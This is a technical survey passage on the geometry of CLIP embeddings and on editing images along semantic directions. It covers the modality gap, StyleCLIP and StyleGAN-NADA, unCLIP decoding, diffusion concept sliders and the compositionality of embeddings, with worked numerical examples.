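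The only comparison of the two approaches here comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed a third method. In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, they measured how close the words each method assigned to an image were to the nouns and verbs in its caption, where 1 would be a perfect match. SpLiCE scored 0.655 and MSAE, a hierarchical sparse autoencoder, scored 0.530. The measure probably favours SpLiCE because its directions start out as words. Even so, SpLiCE described a picture of a person holding a laptop with "protester", "chimney" and "hvac". Yu and colleagues chose that example to make their own method look good, but it shows that a method can have a low reconstruction error and still assign the wrong words.

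### The modality gap

SpLiCE describes an image vector using text vectors, but CLIP places images and text in different regions of the space. To reduce this mismatch, SpLiCE first subtracts each modality's mean. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the separation on 5,000 captioned photographs. The mean image embedding was 0.82 from the mean text embedding, while two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart.

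CLIP can work despite this because its training compares candidates of one kind at a time. If every text embedding y moved by the same vector g, the score of image x with each text would become x·y + x·g. Since x·g is the same for all the texts, their ranking for that image would not change. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found this pattern. Cosines between prompts were 0.70 to 0.90, and those between images were also high. Cosines between prompts and images were far lower, but classification accuracy fell much less.

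Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the encoders' random starting weights. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a standard image network, the average cosine between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights gave different cones even for the same data, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start apart. The contrastive loss then preserves some distance between them. When Liang and colleagues moved the trained image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose. This rise disappeared at higher temperatures, which multiply the cosines by a smaller factor. In a simulation with six image-caption pairs, it also depended on two of the images lying closer to each other's captions than to their own.

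They then trained small models from scratch to separate the effects of initialisation and training. With ordinary initialisation, the gap between the image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they rotated the text embeddings at the start to lie almost on top of the image embeddings, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can create one even when there is almost no gap at the start.

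Later papers disagree about what in training causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the proposed causes in an idealised experiment, still found a gap, and suggested calling it a "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other explanations, including insufficient training and captions that contain less information than their images, and notes that most of the supporting examples used few data pairs. Changing the training can reduce the gap. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) reports that its AlignCLIP model aligns images and texts much more closely.

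The gap between image and text embeddings lies almost entirely along their first principal component. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. The first principal component of the combined image and text embeddings accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. Principal component analysis of a mixed sample will therefore find the difference between images and text before any visual feature.

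### Do text and image differences line up?

Lyu and colleagues encountered the gap when trying to train an editor without text. Their first version learned to edit a face towards a target image's embedding. When they gave it a text embedding instead, it turned every face into nearly the same average face with the requested attribute. The network had been trained on image embeddings, which lie in a different region of the space from text embeddings.

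Such a replacement faces another obstacle besides the gap. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) observes that image vectors contain details, such as lighting, background and camera position, that text vectors lack. A caption usually leaves these out, so its embedding cannot specify one particular photograph.

Differences avoid part of the problem. Suppose each image embedding is x = t + g + r, where t is the embedding of its caption, g the constant gap and r whatever the caption omits. Subtracting one image from another gives

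x₂ − x₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (r₂ − r₁)

Subtraction cancels the gap but leaves the omitted details. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) found that a constant vector approximates the gap well, particularly between class averages. The formula would suggest this, because averaging over a class also averages out much of r. A text difference should therefore match the mean difference between two groups of images better than the difference between two individual photographs.

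Edits became much more accurate when Lyu and colleagues trained their network on image differences and gave it text differences during editing. Their direct evidence that the two kinds of difference align is a two-dimensional plot in which they overlap. But subtraction centres both sets near zero, so they could overlap even if matching image and text differences pointed in unrelated directions. A follow-up paper, *DeltaSpace* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), states that matching differences have high cosine similarity.

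Numerical tests suggest a more modest alignment. A benchmark called SIMAT adds a text difference to an image embedding,

x = I + λ(T_new − T_original)

and checks whether the nearest image shows the requested change. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports a score of 34.5 for CLIP, on a scale up to 100, and 42.3 after further training on captioned photographs. A text encoder and an image encoder trained separately scored 6.1. CLIP's differences clearly share some meaning across modalities, but the edited vector often lands nearer to a wrong image.

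In *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences*, Sam, Willmott and colleagues (2024) subtracted one image's embedding from another's and compared the result with the embedding of a sentence about the difference, such as one about which animal is larger. CLIP chose the right order in 52–55% of cases on four datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning on about 560,000 descriptions of differences, written by a language model, raised accuracy to 59–68%. This result is compatible with DeltaEdit, because the embedding of a sentence about a difference is not the difference between two text embeddings. It does mean that a phrase such as "larger pupils" may be a poor direction on its own, and that a researcher should subtract one complete description from another.

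Language can also describe the difference between two image embeddings. *ZeroCap* (2021) passes this difference to a caption generator guided by CLIP, which writes out a relationship between the images.

### Moving on a sphere

CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and adding a vector usually takes them off it. The usual remedy is to rescale:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

The resulting path is curved, and equal increases in α do not produce equal turns. If x = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), α = 1 turns the embedding by 45°, α = 2 by 63° and α = 3 by 72°, and no value reaches 90°. Any part of d that points along x itself also affects the turn: with α = 1, d = (1, 1) gives (2, 1) before rescaling, a turn of only about 27°. To control the angle directly, one can take the part of d perpendicular to x, scale it to length 1, call it d⊥, and set

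x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · d⊥

Both formulas also change the other coordinates. Adding (0, 0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6, 0) and rescaling gives about (0.57, 0.42, 0.71), so the first two coordinates each fall by 29%. On a sphere, one coordinate can't get larger while all the others stay fixed. A drop in a classifier's score after such a move could therefore come from the added feature or from the decrease in the others.

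In zero-shot classification of a single image, rescaling divides every class's cosine by the same number, so it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. Rescaling many candidates, each by its own length, can change the ranking. When Sharma and Saxena deleted the gap coordinate from image and text embeddings, recall in image-text search (the share of correct matches among the top results) fell by 7.1 percentage points without rescaling and by 14.3 with it.

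Embeddings are also unevenly spread over the sphere. Yu and colleagues first "whiten" them by subtracting the mean and applying Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, so that the variance is about equal in every direction. If they skip this step, their clusters tend to follow the directions of greatest variance and not groups of similar meaning. They then rescale the vectors to length 1 and fit a mixture of clusters, each with the density

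f(u) = C(κ) exp(κ mᵀu)

where m is the direction of the cluster's centre, κ sets how tightly it is packed, and C(κ) makes the density integrate to 1. With 500 clusters, the words attached to an image's clusters matched its caption slightly better than SpLiCE's, at 0.673.

The mixture was also better at detecting unfamiliar images than a single bell-shaped distribution. When each detector was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the mixture wrongly accepted 48% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 68% for the single distribution. When the familiar images showed only rare concepts, the figures were 33% and 75%. Rare concepts seem to form their own clusters away from the overall mean, so a direction averaged over all images may suit common concepts better than rare ones.

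### Readable directions and directions that a model uses

A concept is readable from a direction if an embedding's projection onto that direction predicts whether the concept is present. A downstream model uses the direction if moving the embedding along it changes the model's output. Suppose pupil size corresponds exactly to the second coordinate of an embedding, and a classifier's score is uᵀx with u = (1, 0). Pupil size is then perfectly readable but has no effect on the classifier's score. For any linear score uᵀx, moving the embedding by αd changes the score by α uᵀd, which can't be determined from the embeddings alone because it depends on the classifier's weights u.

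The modality gap is an example of a direction that can be easily read from CLIP's embeddings but that a classifier may not use. Sharma and Saxena could tell images from texts without error by their coordinate along the gap. But *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* argues that a classifier trained only on image embeddings should have weights orthogonal to the gap, because the gap is the same for every image and so cannot help tell images apart.

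Zero-shot classification does use the gap direction, because the texts that define its classes differ slightly along it. Subtracting the images' average gap coordinate b from an image's own coordinate changes the score of class c by −b·t_c, where t_c is the gap coordinate of the class text. If b = 0.6 and two class texts have coordinates of −0.50 and −0.52, their scores rise by 0.300 and 0.312. With CLIP's scaling factor of 100, this difference multiplies the odds of the second class relative to the first by about 3.3. In Sharma and Saxena's experiments, the subtraction changed 27% of predictions, but average accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7% because many of the changes corrected errors. The subtraction also improved searches over a mixed collection of images and texts, where the gap had caused results to be sorted by modality before meaning.

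The best vector for measuring a concept may also differ from the best one for editing it. In Yu and colleagues' whitened space, both are the cluster centre m. In the original space, the measuring weights are Σ^(−1/2)m and the editing step is Σ^(1/2)m. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1 and m = (0.6, 0.8), these vectors are (0.3, 0.8) and (1.2, 0.8), which are about 36° apart. Measuring gives less weight to high-variance coordinates, while editing moves the embedding further along them because typical changes there are larger.

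SpLiCE's word weights are readings in this sense. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* notes that they explain which concepts CLIP "sees", and that SpLiCE does not train a downstream classifier on them. A large weight for "glasses" is therefore evidence about the embedding, but a classifier built on that embedding may not use glasses at all. Yu and colleagues removed or strengthened a "cat" direction and decoded the results into pictures, in which the cat faded or became more prominent. The decoder evidently responds to that direction, but the evidence is a set of examples, with no measure of spillover into other concepts.

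A classifier that was trained separately from CLIP and takes pixels as input cannot use the CLIP embedding directly, so testing whether it relies on the concept requires turning the shifted vector into an image.

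## Editing images with CLIP directions

StyleCLIP pairs CLIP with StyleGAN2, which generates the images. The user supplies a text description, and StyleCLIP uses CLIP's embeddings to find changes to the generator's latent code that bring the image closer to that description. Patashnik and colleagues built three versions, which differ mainly in how much computation they need before the first edit.

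### Optimising one picture at a time

Latent optimisation starts from a photograph that an encoder has inverted to a code w_s in W+. Gradient descent then searches for a code w that minimises

D_CLIP(G(w), t) + λ_L2 ‖w − w_s‖ + λ_ID L_ID(w)

The first term is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the CLIP embeddings of the generated picture and the text t. The second keeps the new code near the original one. The third contains L_ID, the cosine distance between the vectors that the face-recognition network ArcFace computes for the original and edited faces, so it grows as the edited face looks less like the original person. An edit takes 200 to 300 steps, or 98 seconds on one graphics card.

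The weights λ can change which image the search selects. Suppose one candidate code has a CLIP distance of 0.70, lies 5 units from the original and has an identity loss of 0.1, while another has values of 0.65, 8 and 0.4. With λ_L2 = 0.01 and λ_ID = 0.1, the totals are 0.76 and 0.77, so the search selects the first candidate. With λ_ID = 0, they are 0.75 and 0.73, so it selects the second, which fits the text better but looks like someone else. Patashnik and colleagues lowered λ_ID for edits meant to change identity, such as turning a face into a celebrity's. They found the method somewhat sensitive to these settings. This complicates experiments on a classifier, because a researcher who tunes the weights for each photograph is no longer making the same edit each time.

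The objective also has the same form as the one for adversarial examples. This search can only make changes that the generator can produce, so imperceptible adversarial changes are harder to find but still possible.

### From a mapper to a global direction

Patashnik and colleagues trained a latent mapper to avoid a new search for every picture. For one fixed prompt, the mapper takes a code w and returns a step M(w), and the edited picture is G(w + M(w)). It has separate parts for StyleGAN's coarse, middle and fine layers, and its training loss combines CLIP distance, the length of the step and identity loss. Training takes 10 to 12 hours per prompt, and each edit then takes 75 milliseconds. The fine layers mainly control the colour scheme, and leaving out the part for them gave slightly better results for some hairstyles.

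The mapper can produce a different step for each face. To measure how much these steps differed, the researchers applied several mappers to photographs of celebrities and computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of steps for the same prompt. The mean ranged from 0.73 for "purple hair" to 0.84 for "Afro" and "curly". Two random directions in a space of 9,216 dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so the steps were very similar, though a cosine of 0.73 still means an angle of 43°. Even with a mean of 0.73, the steps would have a cosine of about √0.73 ≈ 0.85 with their average direction, on average, so a single direction could replace most of what the mapper did for each face.

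The third version computes such a global direction in StyleSpace. It begins with Δt, the template-averaged difference between a target text and a neutral one. For each style coordinate c, it generates 100 pairs of pictures that differ only in that coordinate, which is five standard deviations below its original value in one picture and five above it in the other. If Δi_c is the difference between the two pictures' CLIP embeddings, the relevance of the coordinate is the average projection

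R_c = mean(Δi_c · Δt)

The global direction Δs has the value R_c at each coordinate c where |R_c| is at least a threshold β, and 0 elsewhere. The edited picture is G(s + αΔs), as before. Generating and embedding the pairs takes about four hours, but the same pairs can be used to turn any text into a direction. Each edit then takes 72 milliseconds.

A case with three style coordinates can be worked by hand. Let Δt = (0.6, 0.8), and let the average changes in the CLIP embedding be (0.10, 0.30), (0.20, 0) and (−0.05, 0.10). The relevances are then

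- 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.30
- 0.20 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.12
- −0.05 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.05

The direction is (0.30, 0.12, 0) with β = 0.10 and (0.30, 0, 0) with β = 0.20. For a picture with the style code (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) and a strength of α = 5, the edited style code is (2.5, 1.1, −0.2) with the lower threshold and (2.5, 0.5, −0.2) with the higher one.

When Patashnik and colleagues edited faces with the prompt "grey hair" and a high threshold β, only the hair changed colour. As β falls, wrinkles appear and the shape of the face changes, because the edit also changes coordinates for other signs of age, which move the embedding towards "grey hair" too. A low threshold may be better for a prompt about age itself, since no single coordinate makes a face look old.

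The threshold keeps coordinates that move the embedding far enough towards the text, whether or not they belong to the attribute. If the wrinkle coordinate in the example had a relevance of 0.35 and the hair coordinate 0.30, no value of β would keep the hair and drop the wrinkles. Coordinates for small features such as pupil size tend to have a small relevance, so the threshold is again more likely to drop them.

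The method also assumes that Δt points in roughly the same direction as the matching difference between images. For individual pictures, alignment was only modest in the numerical tests in the previous section. Averaging over 100 pairs should improve the alignment, because it removes much of what is specific to each picture.

Whether a mapper or a global direction works better depends on the prompt. In the published comparisons, the global direction gave faces some of Donald Trump's visible features but did not capture his identity, while the mapper came closer. With "without wrinkles", the global direction removed the wrinkles and left most other features unchanged, while the mapper failed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the global direction's edits looked much like those made with the single style coordinates that Wu and colleagues had chosen using labelled examples. These comparisons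 are all printed examples, so they don't show how much the edits change other features on average.

*StyleMC* (Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues) introduced a faster way to find a global direction, Δs. The method starts with Δs = 0 and adjusts it by gradient descent on a batch of 128 generated pictures to minimize CLIP distance and an identity loss. During the search, it leaves out the generator's layers above 256×256 pixels. Finding a direction takes about five seconds, and the direction can then be used to edit pictures at full resolution. With 32 pictures, the edits looked slightly unnatural. With 1,024, they were about as good as with 128, but the search took 35 seconds.

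| Method | Preparation | Time per edit | Same direction for every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, optimisation | none | 98 s | no |
| StyleCLIP, mapper | 10–12 hours per prompt | 75 ms | no |
| StyleCLIP, global direction | 4 hours, then any prompt | 72 ms | yes |
| StyleMC | 5 s per prompt | 65 ms | yes |

The two papers used different graphics cards, but that cannot explain a difference between hours and seconds. Kocasarı and colleagues also tried restricting the edit to one style coordinate. This worked for blonde hair, but for a mohawk it produced unrelated changes such as eyeglasses.

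### Retraining the generator

Changing a latent code can only produce images that the generator can already make. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) changes the generator itself, so that a model trained on photographs of faces produces, for example, sketches or werewolves, without using any images of the new kind.

The first attempt was to train the generator to minimise the CLIP distance between its pictures and the target text, but this consistently failed. The generator learned to add small pixel patterns that raised CLIP's score without producing the described object. The training objective also did nothing to keep the pictures varied, since a generator can minimise the distance by always making the one best-scoring picture. StyleCLIP mostly prevents the pixel patterns by keeping the generator fixed, but here the generator's weights were free to change.

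Gal and colleagues therefore compare two copies of the generator. One stays frozen, the other trains, and both receive the same latent code w. The directional loss is

ΔI = E_I(G_train(w)) − E_I(G_frozen(w))

L = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

where E_I is CLIP's image encoder and ΔT is the difference between the embeddings of a target text and a source text, such as "Cat" and "Dog". If ΔT = (1, 0) and ΔI = (0.3, 0.4), the cosine is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Doubling ΔI would leave the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the direction of the change.

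This loss penalises a generator that always makes the same picture, because the differences between many source pictures and one target cannot all be parallel to ΔT. It also makes adversarial pixel changes harder to learn, since they must shift the embedding in the right direction for every latent code. To further limit unwanted changes, each training step adjusts only the layers that a short StyleCLIP optimisation identifies as most relevant to the text.

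The retrained generator largely keeps the arrangement of the original latent space. When Gal and colleagues gave it the code of a real face, it produced the same person in the new style, and existing directions for age, pose and expression still worked. The method works best for styles and fine details. It may work less well for large changes of shape, and it often requires a starting generator whose subject is already fairly similar to the target. When they retrained a dog generator to produce cats, it produced dogs, cats and animals in between, so they added a latent mapper to move all the codes to the cat-like region.

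### Starting from the pictures instead of a prompt

All these methods start from a text description of the edit. *CLIP2StyleGAN* can find edits that no one has specified in advance. It finds the principal components of CLIP's image embeddings, names them, and transfers them to StyleGAN's latent space.

The method names a direction by searching for a weighted mixture of words to place after a phrase such as "a picture of a". The search minimises the cosine distance between the resulting text embedding and the direction, plus a penalty on the entropy of the weights, which favours mixtures of few words. The words closest to the mixture become candidate labels.

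The method uses the mixture's text embedding as the target for the edit, instead of the original image direction, because the embedding combines only a few words. This makes the edit easier to name, but it may lose anything in the pictures that words don't describe.

### Decoding an edited embedding

Another approach is to edit the CLIP embedding first and then generate an image from it. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) built a model for this, called unCLIP, in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. OpenAI released it as DALL·E 2. Its decoder is a diffusion model conditioned on a CLIP image embedding.

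Many different pictures fit one embedding, so the decoder also needs to know the details that CLIP leaves out. To edit an existing picture, Ramesh and colleagues run the denoising process in reverse to recover a noise pattern x_T. Together with the embedding z, this pattern reproduces the picture. They then compute the normalised text difference

d = (z_t − z_t0) / ‖z_t − z_t0‖

where z_t is the embedding of the new description and z_t0 that of the current one. They rotate z towards d and decode the result, with x_T held fixed. Typically they go between 25% and 50% of the way. If z = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), a quarter of the way is a turn of 22.5° and gives (0.92, 0.38), while half gives (0.71, 0.71). The original content therefore becomes weaker as the new content becomes stronger.

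In the printed examples, an adult lion becomes a cub and a winter landscape becomes an autumn one. Ramesh and colleagues report that the method also worked well when they replaced the description of the current picture with a dummy caption such as "a photo", or left out the subtraction. This seems to conflict with DeltaEdit, where the choice of source text mattered a great deal. The rotation starts from the picture's embedding and stops well short of the text vector, which may make it less sensitive to what is subtracted.

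The decoder was trained on image embeddings, so the modality gap affects it. A small decoder given text embeddings directly had an FID of 16.55 (FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better). The FID was 7.99 when a second network first predicted an image embedding from the text.

Decoding can also show what an embedding contains. With x_T fixed and fresh noise added during denoising, the decoder makes variations of a picture. Properties recorded in the embedding stay the same across these variations, while others change. If a cat's pupils varied between versions, editing the embedding alone would probably be a poor way to control them. In difficult examples, the decoder swapped the colours of two objects even when reconstructing unedited pictures.

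Bachard and Maugey (2024), in *SMIC*, use whole images in place of text differences. They add one picture's embedding to another's, rescale the sum and decode it with Stable unCLIP, a public model of the same type. The formula is

z = f(x₁) + αf(x₂)

where f is CLIP's image encoder. As α rose from 0.25 to 2, more and more people appeared in a landscape, until at high values some of the original scene was lost. Subtracting a picture of a river, with α between 0.125 and 1, gradually removed the river. The second embedding contains everything CLIP records about the second picture, including its lighting and style, so this edit is less specific than a difference between matched pictures.

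Bachard and Maugey say that they "prove" that such sums combine meanings, but their evidence is a set of pictures in which the sum looks right. They also found cases where it fails, which they attribute to combinations of concepts that never appeared together in CLIP's training data. An experiment to explain a classifier may well need such combinations, because separating the effects of two features that usually occur together requires pictures in which only one is present.

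Yu and colleagues intervene on a "cat" direction using a similar procedure in whitened coordinates. To remove the cat, they subtract the embedding's projection onto the direction m, restore the vector's original length, reverse the whitening and decode. If the whitened embedding is (3, 4) and m = (1, 0), subtraction gives (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 5). Rescaling therefore increases the second coordinate by 25%, although the edit was meant to change only the cat.

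Decoding can alter a picture even without an edit. Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 photographs through CLIP and an unCLIP decoder six times. The cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the final pictures and the originals averaged 0.59. Pulling each embedding back towards the centre of its cluster in every cycle raised this to 0.67. Preserving the noise pattern x_T, which they did not attempt, would keep the first reconstruction much closer to the original. Even then, as with GAN inversion, the edited picture needs to be compared with an unedited reconstruction.

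### Where the edits go wrong

Some failures come from the generator. Gal and colleagues tried all three versions of StyleCLIP on changes outside the generator's training domain, and none succeeded, even at modest ones such as giving a dog the features of a celebrity. Large changes can also fail when the animals in a dataset look very different from one another. Patashnik and colleagues easily turned tigers into lions but had less success turning them into wolves. They warn that CLIP has a similar limit, since an edit may not match the prompt's meaning if the prompt maps to a part of the embedding space that contains few images.

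An image can have a high CLIP score without showing what the prompt describes. Ramesh and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an apple with a label that reads "iPod". CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. Yet when the decoder generated pictures from the same embedding, they usually showed apples and never iPods, so the embedding still contained information about the apple. An optimiser that seeks a high score for "iPod" could in principle succeed by adding text to the image. Researchers therefore need people or an independent classifier to confirm that an edit has worked.

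CLIP's associations also affect every edit it steers. When Gal and colleagues retrained a face generator with the word "doctor", it produced mostly men, and with "nurse" it produced mostly women, because the loss is lower when the generator reproduces whatever CLIP associates with the word. As a partial remedy, they replaced the difference between text embeddings with the difference between the average embedding of three to five example images and that of 16 generated ones. The user can then choose balanced examples, but with so few images, some accidental similarity among them is likely to remain.

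Kocasarı and colleagues mention that applying makeup can also make a face look younger, and they increase the weight of the identity loss to reduce this effect. The association could come from CLIP, from the generator's training photographs or from both. Either way, CLIP's score for "young" would be a poor measure of how much younger the face had become, because the makeup alone might raise it.

### Directions inside diffusion models

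Newer editing methods mostly use diffusion models, where it is less obvious which vector to move. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists several candidates, including the representation of the prompt, the compressed image that the model denoises and the network's internal activations. These models often encode the prompt with a frozen CLIP text encoder, but according to the paper, the single vector that CLIP uses to compare a text with images is not relevant to the final picture. An image therefore cannot be edited simply by adding a direction from CLIP's shared embedding space to that vector.

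One option is to edit the activations at the narrowest layer of the denoising network, which researchers call h-space. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how an earlier method, Asyrp, does this. Asyrp first recovers the noise pattern for a real photograph, then denoises it again with the rule

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t(x_t, h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(x_t, h_t)

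Here x_t is the noisy picture at step t and h_t is the activation. P_t is the model's current estimate of the finished picture, ᾱ is a number set by the noise schedule, and D_t is the term that leads from this estimate to the next, slightly less noisy picture. Asyrp adds the semantic direction Δh_t only to the first term, during the steps in which the model determines the high-level content.

Using two different activations requires running the network twice at each step. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) compared these edits with ones that used the same shifted activation throughout, and found them very similar once the size of the shift was adjusted. The comparison is based on sample pictures, but it suggests that the direction in h-space matters more than using different activations for the two terms.

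*Concept Sliders* (2023) moves the model's weights instead. Each slider is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trained addition to the weight matrices:

W′ = W + μBA

B and A are thin matrices with few parameters, and the user varies μ to change the strength of the edit. *FreeSliders* (2025) explains how to train a slider from text. The adapted model learns to match a combination of the original model's noise predictions for a neutral, a positive and a negative prompt. This combination resembles a text difference, but it uses the model's predictions rather than CLIP's embedding space. Denoising begins with the original weights, and the adapter switches on only at a chosen step.

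For properties that are hard to put into words, *Concept Sliders* trains on pairs of pictures, A before the change and B after it, with the loss

‖ε₋(x_t^A, t) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(x_t^B, t) − ε‖²

where ε is the noise added to the picture, and ε₋ and ε₊ are the model's predictions with the adapter applied negatively and positively. The adapter thus learns whatever distinguishes B from A. Pairs that differed only in pupil size could be more useful here than any prompt. The same procedure can transfer StyleGAN's directions to a diffusion model, with pictures from before and after a StyleGAN edit as the pairs. Any consistent spillover in those pictures would presumably be transferred too.

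In 2026, much of the research still uses these methods as a reference point. *CASL* (2026), which looks for sparse internal features that match named concepts, uses Concept Sliders as its baseline, trained for 1,000 steps on the old Stable Diffusion v1.4. *FreeSliders* aims to avoid training and extends sliders to audio and video. Researchers also still edit CLIP embeddings directly to study what they contain, as in the 2026 unCLIP experiments by Yu and colleagues.

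*LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (October 2026) applies the idea to a recent image-editing model. FLUX.1 Kontext makes pictures by following a learned velocity field, which specifies how the noisy picture should change at each moment. The method trains a small adapter on very few examples, runs the model with the adapter's weight set to +s and then to −s, and extracts a direction between "lights on" and "lights off" from the two passes. Changing the sign of the weight then turns the lights on or off.

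A trained slider controls one property precisely, but another property would need another adapter. StyleSpace already has thousands of coordinates, so a program can change them one at a time and record how a classifier responds. Trained sliders are better suited to testing a feature that the researcher already suspects the classifier uses.

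## Do directions combine? Tests on embeddings and on images

An experiment on two features that usually occur together needs pictures with each feature alone, with both and with neither. Two semantic directions could supply all four kinds only if they combine. That means the vector for "blue car" must be roughly the sum of a general mean, a "blue" part and a "car" part, and the same "blue" part must also work for "blue house".

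### Ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call such parts "ideal words". They write the embedding of a combination as

u(blue, car) ≈ u₀ + u_blue + u_car

where u₀ is the mean over all combinations, and u_blue is the mean over everything blue, minus u₀. Of all additive approximations, this one has the smallest total squared error. The ideal word for "blue" differs from CLIP's embedding of the word "blue", and it depends on which objects are in the set.

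For a set of two colours and two objects, suppose the embeddings are as follows:

| | Car | House | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 5) | (5, 7) | (3, 6) |
| Red | (3, 1) | (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Mean | (2, 3) | (5, 5) | (3.5, 4) |

Then u_blue = (3, 6) − (3.5, 4) = (−0.5, 2) and u_car = (2, 3) − (3.5, 4) = (−1.5, −1). Adding both to the mean gives (1.5, 5), while the true vector for "blue car" is (1, 5). The remainder, (−0.5, 0), is specific to the combination. Over the whole table, the squared remainders add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean to 31, so the parts explain a share R² = 1 − 1/31, or 97%, of the variation.

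Arbitrary vectors would not fit nearly as well. If every vector were exactly the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, the 100 vectors for ten colours and ten objects would span at most 19 dimensions. In CLIP, exact additivity would also make colour and object independent given the image. CLIP's probabilities are proportional to exponentials of dot products, so adding a colour vector and an object vector multiplies a colour factor by an object factor. The ratio between the probabilities of "blue" and "red" would then be the same whatever noun followed.

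Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on MIT-States, a set of photographs each labeled with an adjective and a noun. CLIP chose the right pair for 7.7% of images when each image was compared with captions for all 28,175 pairs. Its accuracy was 11.5% with just 360 ideal words and 10.0% with captions for the separate real words. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe pictures, the full captions did best (12.4%), followed by the ideal words (10.8%) and the real words (8.4%). The approximation therefore loses little accuracy and sometimes improves it, perhaps because averaging removes quirks of individual captions. But all these accuracies are low. Even on MIT-States, CLIP identified the adjective in only 21.4% of images when using the ideal words.

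Averaging can also remove an unwanted attribute. To classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark, Trager and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each hair caption worded for men and for women. The lowest accuracy for any group rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

Their retrieval test was to find photographs that match a sentence about one particular garment, given five example pictures of it. They embedded the sentence with a generic word such as "shirt", added the mean image embedding of the particular shirt, and subtracted the mean image embedding of shirts in general. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the right picture always comes first and 50 when it always comes second, was 37.0. PALAVRA, a method that trains a new word for each garment, scored 28.4, and the sentence alone scored 17.6. Without the subtraction, the score fell to 22.1,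 presumably because subtracting one image vector from another cancels the modality gap.

*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for parts made by averaging image embeddings. It tested them on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple coloured shapes. A linear model predicted combinations such as "red sphere" from the scores for "red" and "sphere" with a mean average precision of up to 0.971 (1 is perfect).

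### What unseen combinations require

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what an embedding must look like if a model is to recognise combinations it has never been trained on. They hold the encoder fixed and train a linear readout for each concept, such as colour or shape, on some of the possible combinations. They set three requirements:

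- Divisibility: the readout has a region of the space for every combination, so that it can predict each of them.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classifies all of them correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for any image.

For concepts with two values each, they prove that readouts trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss can meet these requirements only if each embedding is a sum of one part per concept and the step that changes one concept is perpendicular to the step that changes any other. The converse also holds. With k concepts there are 2^k combinations. The theorem covers training sets that contain any 2^(k−1) + 1 of them, just over half, and training sets that contain only k + 1, made up of a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one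 concept.

The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent, when a linear boundary can separate the classes, tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. A small example shows why additivity alone is not enough. Suppose the red cube is at (0, 0), the blue cube at (2, 0), the red sphere at (2, 2) and the blue sphere at (4, 2). These positions are additive, since changing red to blue always adds (2, 0) and changing a cube to a sphere always adds (2, 2). If a colour readout is trained on everything except the blue cube, the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line x = 3, halfway between the two spheres, and the blue cube at x = 2 falls on the red side. If changing a cube to a sphere adds (0, 2) instead, the two steps are perpendicular. The boundary is then x = 1 whichever combination is missing from the training set, and the readout gets all four right.

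Embeddings from pretrained models are only partly a sum of separate parts for each concept. Uselis and colleagues estimated the parts by averaging, as for ideal words, in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families (DINO learns from images without captions). They used only the portion of each embedding that linear readouts use, and equalised the variance across its directions so that a few large ones would not dominate. R² was 0.4–0.6 on three datasets, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline, so the separate parts leave roughly half of the variation unexplained. Steps for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder.

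To relate this structure to performance, Uselis and colleagues trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on the unseen combinations, and an untrained CLIP-type encoder scored lowest on both. The correlation persisted when the training share varied from 0.1% to 99.9%. However, this is a correlation across models, and some other property of the better models may raise both R² and accuracy.

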